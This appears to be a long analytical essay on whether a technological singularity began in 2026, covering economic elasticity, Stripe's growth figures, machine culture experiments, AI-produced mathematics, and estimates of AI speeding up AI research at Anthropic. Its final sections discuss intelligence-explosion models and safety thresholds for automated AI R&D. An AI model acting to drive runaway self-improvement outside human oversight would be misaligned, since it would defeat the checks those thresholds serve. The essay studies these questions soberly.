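In the first case, elasticity is above 1, and a growing share of the economy improves as fast as computers do. Quiggin's example is communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990, at least for whatever engineers could digitise. In the second case, computing becomes almost free, its contribution to growth fades, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Growth stays at its familiar rate only if the elasticity remains very close to 1, which he calls a knife-edge.

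In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), Quiggin says that the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. He applies the question to tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies charge for. He thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and change most others little, in which case investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres.

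The quantity in this argument is the right one to watch, but past elasticities may be a poor guide. People have bought computing mainly to store, send and calculate things. If computers could also cook, nurse and repair roofs, people would buy them with the money they now spend on other people's work. Quiggin allows for this, saying that superintelligent agents would grow fast enough to take over the economy.

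### Stripe's singularity

The payments company Stripe (2026) told its investors on 19 August that it was buying OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different AI models. Token use on OpenRouter had grown by 9% a week since the start of the year, a rate that would increase it nearly ninetyfold in a year. But this figure counts tokens, not the money spent on them, and OpenRouter may have taken customers from competitors, so we can't infer the elasticity from it.

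But the letter attracted attention because Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, told investors they had decided that "January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". They called the term fuzzy and said they meant a large change in long-run trends, such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies. They had adopted the label well before they had figures for the half-year. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison recalls opening the company's conference on "day 119 of the singularity", which was 29 April.

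Gizmodo's *What if this was how you found out the singularity has begun* objects that new companies are the letter's only meaningful evidence. Stripe later gave Fortune more detail, which Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity*.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Stripe's net revenue, first half of 2026 | Up 41% on a year earlier |
| New sign-ups to Stripe | Up 50%, the largest rise ever |
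| Companies formed through Atlas, Stripe's incorporation service | More than doubled |
| Revenue of the median new customer | 50% higher than for 2025's new customers at the same stage |

These are large changes, but Stripe can grow without the economy doing so. Atlas now handles more than a quarter of all incorporations in Delaware, the state where many American start-ups register. If its share had doubled from an eighth to a quarter while total incorporations stayed the same, Atlas would have formed twice as many companies. Stripe says its customers grow faster than the economy partly because innovative businesses are more likely to choose it.

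The median new customer's revenue is better evidence than the number of sign-ups. If AI had merely made it easy to register companies that never sell anything, median revenue would probably have fallen, but it rose. This suggests something has changed for new online businesses, although it could also reflect a larger share of AI companies, which tend to grow quickly.

National data show a more modest change. According to Kahn, the Nasdaq Economic Institute analysed US Census Bureau figures and found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms was roughly flat. The institute attributes the rise to AI agents, which let owners work without employees. That is plausible, but the count alone does not distinguish a founder who now does the work of ten people from someone who lost a job and became a freelancer. Tax records showing what these firms earn and what their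 owners did before would help distinguish them.

Stripe's size also limits what its figures can show about the whole economy. Its customers' payments equal almost 2% of world output. Even if those payments had grown by 41%, like Stripe's revenue, and all of the increase had been new output, they would have added less than one percentage point to world growth. In practice, much of the increase would have been money moved from other businesses.

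The letter supports the claim that starting a company has become easier and that the pace is hard to keep up with. People are outpaced in this weak sense, but the letter gives no sign that they are displaced, since the owner of a one-person firm still chooses what to sell and can switch the agents off.

### If output misses the change

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces, may be the wrong measure for detecting a singularity. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near* (Sanders, 2026) describes a podcast in which the head of OpenAI said that AI would make society far richer while pushing prices down. "GDP may go down," Altman said, but people's quality of life would rise a lot. Moll and Imas, who expect much slower growth, also accept that GDP may miss some of the benefits of AI.

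Suppose an accountant charges $400 to prepare a tax return and an AI system starts doing it equally well for $2. A customer who switches spends $398 less on tax preparation. If they spend the savings on restaurant meals, total spending is unchanged. Total spending falls only if people save the money without anyone investing it, or if they choose to work and earn less.

Economists, however, usually measure growth in real GDP, which corrects for changes in price. If statisticians recognise that the $2 tax return is the same service, they record a fall in price but not in output. Altman's prediction is therefore easy to accept for dollar spending but harder to accept for real output. Real GDP could still fall if people used free software to do for themselves what they used to pay for, because GDP leaves out unpaid work at home. It could also miss improvements that statisticians struggle to price,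 such as a better diagnosis.

This reply can make the hypothesis impossible to disprove. If fast growth confirms a singularity and falling output is also compatible with one, GDP can't be used to test for it. Anyone who rejects GDP as a measure should say beforehand what else a singularity would change.

Some alternatives do not depend on prices. Altman also predicted that AI would end the common cold, and doctors can test that by counting infections. Other candidates are life expectancy, the number of homes built, and the hours an ordinary person has to work to pay for a home or a year of care for an elderly parent. If AI transformed daily life while GDP stood still, several of these measures should improve much faster than in earlier decades.

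The prices of work that is hard to automate would also help to show which side is right. If essential human tasks limit growth, nursing, plumbing and childcare should become more expensive relative to what machines make. If machines take over those tasks too, their relative prices should fall, even if total output does not rise.

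## Culture produced and passed on by machines: experiments and the case of mathematics

A new proof or turn of phrase would barely show up in economic statistics, so we can't tell from slow growth whether culture has begun to evolve in machines. Moravec expected machines to eventually take over all of culture from people. In 2023 Levin Brinkmann and colleagues proposed a framework, which they called "machine culture", for studying how far this has gone. They divided cultural evolution into variation (something new appears), transmission (others pick it up) and selection (some versions spread and others die out). According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), they argued that machines are changing all three at once.

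### What machines already do

The best-known example of machine-made variation is the 37th move that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played in a game against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The program estimated the chance that a person would choose that move at about one in ten thousand. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Most of what machines add to culture is more ordinary, such as drafts of emails and reports. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) estimates from word frequencies that 89% of biomedical papers contained excess chatbot vocabulary by the end of 2025. Scientists used chatbots for about 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections and 32% of those in methods sections.

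Machines transmit culture when a chatbot explains how to prune a rose or what a treaty says. Recommendation algorithms also influence whom people learn from. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes them as rewiring the social networks through which culture spreads, and asks how much diversity platforms give up when they aim to keep users engaged.

The same algorithms take part in selection, because a song they never recommend is unlikely to become popular. People also select among machines when they abandon chatbots they dislike, and companies train new models on users' ratings. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) calls language models both products of cultural evolution and new agents within it. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes machines as supplying variation in language while people and institutions still do the selecting. A culture that no longer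 needed people would have to carry out all three processes without them, and experiments on populations of AI systems test whether it could.

### Conventions among copies of a model

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five interactions, but it was not told that a wider population existed, and there was no reward for agreement across the group.

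The whole population still settled on one letter. This happened by about the 15th round with three of the four models, and took longer with the oldest. Populations of 200 agreed at a similar speed.

Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, even when single agents had no initial preference. In a game with only the letters Q and M, agents based on one model chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction. By the third, they chose it 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to the same experience when the letters were swapped. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, whereas an agent with the reverse history chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated interactions amplified this asymmetry, and the population usually settled on M. Testing one copy of a model is therefore not enough to predict what many copies will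 do together.

The experimenters also added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. In similar experiments with people, about 25% of the group was enough. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

These populations pass on a convention and select one version of it without central direction. But the researchers supplied the letters, the scoring and the memory, and the winning letter is no better than the losing one. Nothing accumulates either, because the game can't develop further once every member uses M, whereas Morgan and Feldman consider human culture distinctive because it keeps developing.

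Larger populations don't necessarily involve more independent agents. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) runs the two-word game for up to 100,000 rounds. With 1,000 agents, that would be 100 million interactions, too many to query a language model for each one. The researchers instead took the probabilities with which four models respond to each possible memory, and simulated agents drew their words from those probabilities. This simulation can show how a convention spreads through a network, but its agents cannot invent a third word.

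Agents have more freedom outside the laboratory, but it is harder to tell what people contributed. Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon had about 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned them, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent. Owners also tell their agents what to do. A startling post on such a forum is poor evidence of machine culture unless researchers can see the instructions that led to it.

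Chains of models retelling a text are easier to interpret. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave a ChatGPT model stories from earlier experiments on people and had it retell its own retellings. Like people, it tended to keep content such as threats, negative events and gender stereotypes. Jérémy Perez and colleagues later ran longer chains with several models and found that texts drifted towards particular levels of traits such as positivity. The drift was stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom.

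Copying between models is therefore biased as well as noisy, because the errors tend to push texts in the same direction. The homing pigeons described earlier also copied imperfectly, but their routes improved over five generations. A pigeon on a bad route has to fly further, whereas a retelling chain has no penalty for a bad story.

### What people learn from machines

Go provides the longest record of people adopting ideas from machines. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves were better than earlier novelties. The rating method may exaggerate the improvement slightly, because a program is likely to rate highly the moves that players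 learned from similar programs. But such programs beat every human player, so playing more like them is mostly a real improvement.

Players seem to have learned from the machines that some old rules of thumb were wrong, which left them freer to experiment. If they had only memorised machine moves, novelty would have fallen once everyone knew them.

Whether an idea lasts among people depends on how hard it is to learn. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) tested this with 30 populations, each with five generations of eight members. Half had three machines in the first generation and only people afterwards, while the rest had no machines. A machine's strategy could persist long after the machines had gone if people rarely found it by themselves but could learn and teach it easily. The study also describes strategies that people can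 neither learn nor preserve, so people can benefit from them only while they keep the machine.

Machines also affect speech. Hiromu Yakura, Brinkmann and colleagues examined more than 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and about 770,000 podcast episodes, and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in speech after its release in late 2022. The podcasts are important because a lecturer may read out a script written by a chatbot, which would not show that the lecturer had picked up the word. Words also go in and out of fashion for other reasons, so researchers have to compare each word's rise with its earlier trend and with similar words.

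The spread of "delve" is a minor finding. Chatbots learned the word from human writing and made it more common, without changing what people could express. But the scale of their influence is new. A popular author's readers also read other authors, while one model can talk with hundreds of millions of people and repeat its preferences in every conversation.

### When models train on their own output

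Machine writing also ends up in the data that developers use to train later models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and found that rare content disappeared first and quality then declined. They called this model collapse.

Part of the loss would occur even if every model were a perfect copyist. Suppose a phrase appears in one of 1,000 sentences, and a model that has learned all the frequencies exactly writes 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If it is missing, the next model has no way of learning it. Geneticists use the same mathematics for small populations that lose genes by chance:

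Hₜ = H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

H is the chance that two randomly chosen sentences differ, n is the number of sentences in each generation, and t is the number of generations. With 100 sentences, H falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 generations on average. With 1,000 sentences, the same fall takes 1,000 generations. A larger body of text slows the loss, much as a larger population of toolmakers would have slowed it in Tasmania. Real models also make errors, which add to the damage.

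The formula assumes that each generation is trained only on the previous one's output. If developers keep some of the original text in the training data, lost phrases can return. In the example, if 100 of every 1,000 training sentences were human-written, a missing phrase would have about a 10% chance of reappearing in each generation. Shumailov and colleagues found much less deterioration when they kept 10% of the original data.

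Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024 that keeping the old text and adding new text to it can also prevent collapse. In their simplest mathematical case, replacing the old text adds the same error every time, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If the text accumulates, generation i adds only about 1/i² of the initial error. The total is then at most 1.55 times the initial error after ten generations and never exceeds about 1.64 times, however long the process runs.

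An outside test can do even more to stop bad habits from spreading. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from games against itself, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The rules of Go decided who won each game, so a habit could not spread just because the program had it. A program that checks proofs does the same for mathematics, although it rejects only wrong proofs and would accept a thousand correct ones that were nearly identical.

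Model collapse thus limits cultures cut off from both fresh material and outside tests, and machine culture need not be cut off from both. But many parts of culture have no outside test equivalent to winning at Go. Whether a novel or a political slogan succeeds depends on its audience, and if the audience also consisted of machines, nothing would correct a drift away from what people value.

### The comparison with print

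In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents. A market condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into a price without being an intelligent agent itself. A large model similarly summarises and reorganises what people have written, losing some of it. If that is all it does, culture still evolves among people, who have a powerful new way of consulting one another.

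This view accounts well for "delve" and for the retelling chains, in which the models reproduced human preferences. It also explains why models can provide so much information about subjects without any experience of them. It fits AlphaGo Zero less well, because that program had no human games to summarise. The comparison with a printing press also doesn't explain how a machine could prove a theorem, since a press can only spread one.

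Farrell and colleagues could answer that AlphaGo Zero is not a large model trained on text, and that recombining old knowledge often produces something new, just as a price may contain information that no single trader had. That is a fair reply about novelty, but it blurs the distinction between a technology and a discoverer. If a system can work for hours on an open problem and find a new proof, calling it a summary of human culture explains little about what it can do beyond where its methods came from.

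Their comparison with bureaucracies is also less reassuring than the one with print. Bureaucracies act, and people who depend on one may be unable to change its decisions. A large model could be a cultural technology in this sense and still displace people. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* treats AI as something between a humanlike partner and a neutral tool, and expects it to change how culture evolves, not just how fast.

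### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best place to test these ideas, because its culture has accumulated for thousands of years and computers can check its results. It is also open-ended in Morgan and Feldman's sense, because each theorem can become a step in the proof of another.

Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of new math preprints mentioning AI help rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, though only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half mentioned any AI help, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

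Some of the increase may reflect more honest reporting, because authors do not always say what they use. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes checking every new paper in two fields over five days in September for statements about AI use. He contacted authors partly to remind them that they are responsible for reporting their methods.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 research papers written by AI, by the count in Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The model solved about 9% of the problems if each group corresponds to one problem, or 18% if each paper does. Human mathematicians also fail to solve most of the open problems they attempt, but they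 cannot attempt as many as the model did.

People did little to steer the individual proofs. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still supplied the problems, which made sense within a field that earlier mathematicians had built.

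The Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, followed in November. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it working with the company's model Claude. He announced the result in four pages and published a Lean proof of 17 million lines the same day. Reading that proof at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

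Everyday research involves more supervision. The mathematician Najib Idrissi asks models to find references, write code, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) says that when one model gives him a promising argument, he has two or three others look for mistakes and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because the models' errors are not independent. He was writing about publicly available models, at a time when OpenAI had kept its strongest one in-house.

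### Proof without understanding

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal protested that the mass production of proofs endangers the human culture of mathematics. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, quotes their view that the subject aims at "conceptual understanding and insight", not only at solved problems. One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

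*Math after AI* (2026) explains that problems became so important because solving an open one is the easiest way for mathematicians to show that they have done something new and interesting, and with luck the solution contains an idea that others can use. But a machine can solve a problem without anyone learning from it. The essay also describes how remarkable it is that undergraduates can learn general relativity and quantum mechanics, which took brilliant people generations to work out. Cumulative culture depends on this kind of simplification, since nobody has time to repeat all the work of their predecessors.

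A proof that nobody can absorb is like the unlearnable strategies in the experiment with 30 populations. People can rely on the result, but they need a machine to extend it. The difference is that someone may later find a shorter proof that people can learn. Mathematicians wrote nearly unreadable proofs long before AI, including one from 1963 that fills more than 250 journal pages.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that we should preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not keep machines from solving problems to protect a familiar way of working. He is right that an unsolved problem has no value just for being unsolved. But the medallists also worry about training. A student can learn a great deal from spending three years on a problem, even if the answer is minor, but may not start if a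 machine could solve it within hours.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. They propose judging mathematicians less by their papers and more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. Mathematicians would spend more time interpreting what machines find and repairing the existing literature. This might well preserve understanding, but it assumes that governments and universities will keep paying for that understanding when they can get theorems more cheaply from machines.

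### Who counts as the author

In May 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Erdős unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The only listed author was "OpenAI". *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected to singling out the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because the whole company had made it possible. Most publishers do not accept AI tools as authors because they hold that a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. Anthropic, by contrast, has listed Claude as an author.

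The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves authorship for people. Its list of signatories has 4,440 names. Some mathematicians refused to sign because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof can deserve the credit. *Quick clarification on authorship* replies that the declaration takes a political position and does not claim to deduce it from a universal concept of an author.

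Both sides have a point, because authorship has always shown who had the ideas and who must answer for mistakes. A machine can now have the ideas without being able to answer for the mistakes. Naming a model as the author would make the historical record more accurate, but it would not mean that the model had chosen the problem or decided to publish.

### Are mathematicians outpaced or displaced?

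Machines are outpacing mathematicians at solving problems. OpenAI released 722 papers faster than anyone could read them, and no one can follow the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports grief and anger among mathematicians, one of whom warns that without adaptation "there's just no more math in 50 years".

Displacement would require machines to take over decisions about what mathematicians study, teach and consider important. There are early signs that AI influences what scientists in general choose to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but usually brought their own idea and asked for criticism when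 working on a specific question. They could reject its suggestions, so the decisions were still theirs. All three researchers work for OpenAI. The scientists had enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan, so others may rely on AI less.

Mathematicians have also shown that they can still change course. Students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would spend 40 hours using AI to work on unsolved problems, with $1 million each in computing credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. About 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it, and another 2,000 people applied to take part or judge, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. After Tao and a Caltech professor got the two sides talking, the organisers decided to look for new proofs of old results instead. Both AI companies dropped out, and other sponsors replaced them.

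But the companies have gained power over mathematics. They choose which famous problems to attack and when to announce the answers, and they control who can use the strongest models. A decision at a company in San Francisco may make a decade of a mathematician's work pointless. The mathematician has then lost control to the people who own the machines rather than to the machines themselves, though the two may feel much the same.

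As of December 2026, machines produce much of the variation in mathematics and proof checkers do part of the selection, but people still pose most of the questions and judge which answers matter. Machines would displace mathematicians if they also chose the problems, built on one another's results and selected which results to keep, and if no person could follow the work well enough to redirect it.

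## AI that speeds up AI research, and the claims that the singularity has begun

Unlike proving a theorem, which hardly improves a machine's mathematical ability, finding a better way to train AI can help to build a better machine. Good described this loop in 1965. AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, and in 2026 several of their leaders said that the singularity had begun or was near.

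### The loop on a fixed number of chips

Chip factories take years to build, so the fastest version of the loop would have to run on existing chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines this case, starting from the point at which AI can do every task in AI research. Better training methods and more efficient programs would then let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would find further improvements.

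Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers are enough to run twice as many researchers on the same chips. The first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling needs three papers, two researchers write them in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it needs six, they take three months, and progress slows down. If it needs four, they take two months again, so progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

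Eth and Davidson express this as r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total effort ever spent on improving it doubles. "Software" here covers ability as well as efficiency, so a gain in ability counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

One doubling of software therefore takes 1/r doublings of total effort, and each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work, so the time changes by a factor of:

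2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. When r is 3, the factor is 0.63, so each doubling takes 37% less time than the last. The table shows the length of each doubling in days, assuming the first takes a month. Eth and Davidson chose that starting point only for illustration.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 |
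| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 30 | 27 | 24 | 22 | 19 |
| 1.9 | 30 | 22 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. It would reach infinity after about nine months if r stayed at 1.2, and after less than three months if r stayed at 3. In practice, r would fall as software approached the physical limits of the chips. Eth and Davidson don't know how far away those limits are.

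When r is below 1, progress slows over time, but it can be fast at first. With r at 0.7, the five doublings in the table take ten months and make the software 32 times as capable. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that the best AI systems were already improving about 64-fold a year, counting better chips and higher spending. So even with r below 1, AI that could already do all AI research might improve for one more year at roughly that pace.

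### Estimating r from human research

No AI system does all AI research yet, so researchers estimate r from the human record by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing needed to run image recognition at a given standard fell to an eighteenth of what it had been, halving about every 15 months. The computing needed to train language models to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. For programs that play the video game Dota, it halved every 25 days over a short period.

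Eth and Davidson settle on about six months for language models. They conclude that software probably improved faster than the research effort grew, which would put r above 1. But they measure effort by the number of researchers in the field, most of whom were not working on the best systems. Their data also mainly cover efficiency, although they think new abilities have mattered more.

More recent estimates support the same conclusion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, but warns that such findings rely on limited data and simplified models. Even that range leaves much uncertainty, since the fifth doubling in the table takes 19 days at one end and eight at the other.

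The human record is also hard to apply to the loop, because employers kept giving researchers more computing for experiments while they made these improvements. In the loop, the number of chips stays the same.

### If experiments run short of computing

Extra AI researchers would add less if they had to wait for computing to test their ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates how much less by giving computing about two-thirds of the weight in AI research and researchers one-third. If computing is fixed, doubling the number of researchers then adds only 26% to total research input. The returns fall to about a third of their previous value, which takes them below 1. Even an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 0.6.

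This calculation assumes the weights. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers can make up for scarce computing. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure Nordhaus also used for machines and workers. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop depends on r as before. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits the research input however many AI researchers there are. The loop could then accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because it would make progress explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

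They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that researchers and computing are good substitutes.

Their second model counts experiments instead of computing. As the best models grow, experiments at close to full scale need more computing, so the price of each experiment rose faster than salaries. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, and although a negative value is impossible in theory, this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

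The second model accounts for the possibility that a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, but it depends on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-scale experiments had never changed, and they admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their study shows that the answer matters a great deal but doesn't settle it.

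Eth and Davidson argued that better methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu note that better methods make training and experiments more efficient in the same proportion, so if developers use the gain to build a more advanced model, they can run no more experiments near that model's scale than before. AI researchers would escape this limit only if they became better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones.

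Other shortages could also slow the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four: human labour for tasks that AI cannot do, computing to run the AI researchers, computing to train their successors, and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the shortage of human labour. In its model, each advance increases the research a chip can do and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. So a loop limited by human labour today could speed up as people's share of the work falls, though the model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments.

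AI companies could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning their research teams different computing budgets and comparing what the teams discover, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes. Until then, forecasts of the loop's speed rest largely on judgement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the chance that the loop would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year at about 60%.

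### From slower programmers to a faster company

The loop can only start if AI makes researchers faster, and early evidence suggested it slowed them down. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer (plausible range 2% to 39%) to finish tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

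That result describes tools that are now very old. METR (2026) said in February that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but that its newer data were very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some developers also had several AI agents working at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took.

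Anthropic then reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' useful output under each standard economic model he used. He stressed that some of his colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

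Readers of Kwa's post pointed out that more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Suppose a researcher spent half the day coding and the other half on work that every piece of code required, such as planning and checking. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher could plan and check all day, but would produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that people now put less thought into each line, or write code that wasn't worth the trouble before. One reader described testing more product ideas than before while finding good ones about as often, which is still useful, but much less so than finding eight times as many good ideas.

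The best measurement so far is of the models rather than the code. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that they used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

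The estimate is less solid than its range suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are easier to train for than most real work. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

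Outsiders also can't check the most important step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its conclusions freely, but the reasons for the 80% figure are not public. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

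### Why a doubling would be a large change

To double its rate of progress, a company has to speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards through the steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from both better methods and more training computing. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
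2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments doesn't speed up, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, the square of the previous figure.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. Cotra's guess for the present is a speed-up of about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the programmers METR studied in 2025 were wrong even about whether AI was helping them. The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress were 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the first two steps would require researchers to work only about three times as fast.

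In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's findings to estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Attributing 80% of the increase in speed, from 1 to 1.9, to AI gives this figure. The various figures measure different things and are easy to confuse.

| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Pace of progress in Anthropic's models | METR |
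| 1.7 times | The same pace, counting only AI's contribution | Lifland and colleagues |
| More than 2 times | Researchers' output, inferred from code | Kwa |
| About 10 times | Researchers' speed needed to double progress | Cotra |
| About 12 times | Staff members' impression of their own speed-up | Cotra |

Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for this, which is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

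AI that speeds up AI research creates a runaway loop only if each improvement increases the speed-up enough to make the next improvement come sooner. A company whose researchers worked at a constant ten times their old speed would get a large one-off increase in its rate of progress, then slow down as ideas got harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the gains were not large enough for a runaway loop by September 2026 but were probably getting close.

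### Doing research and judging it

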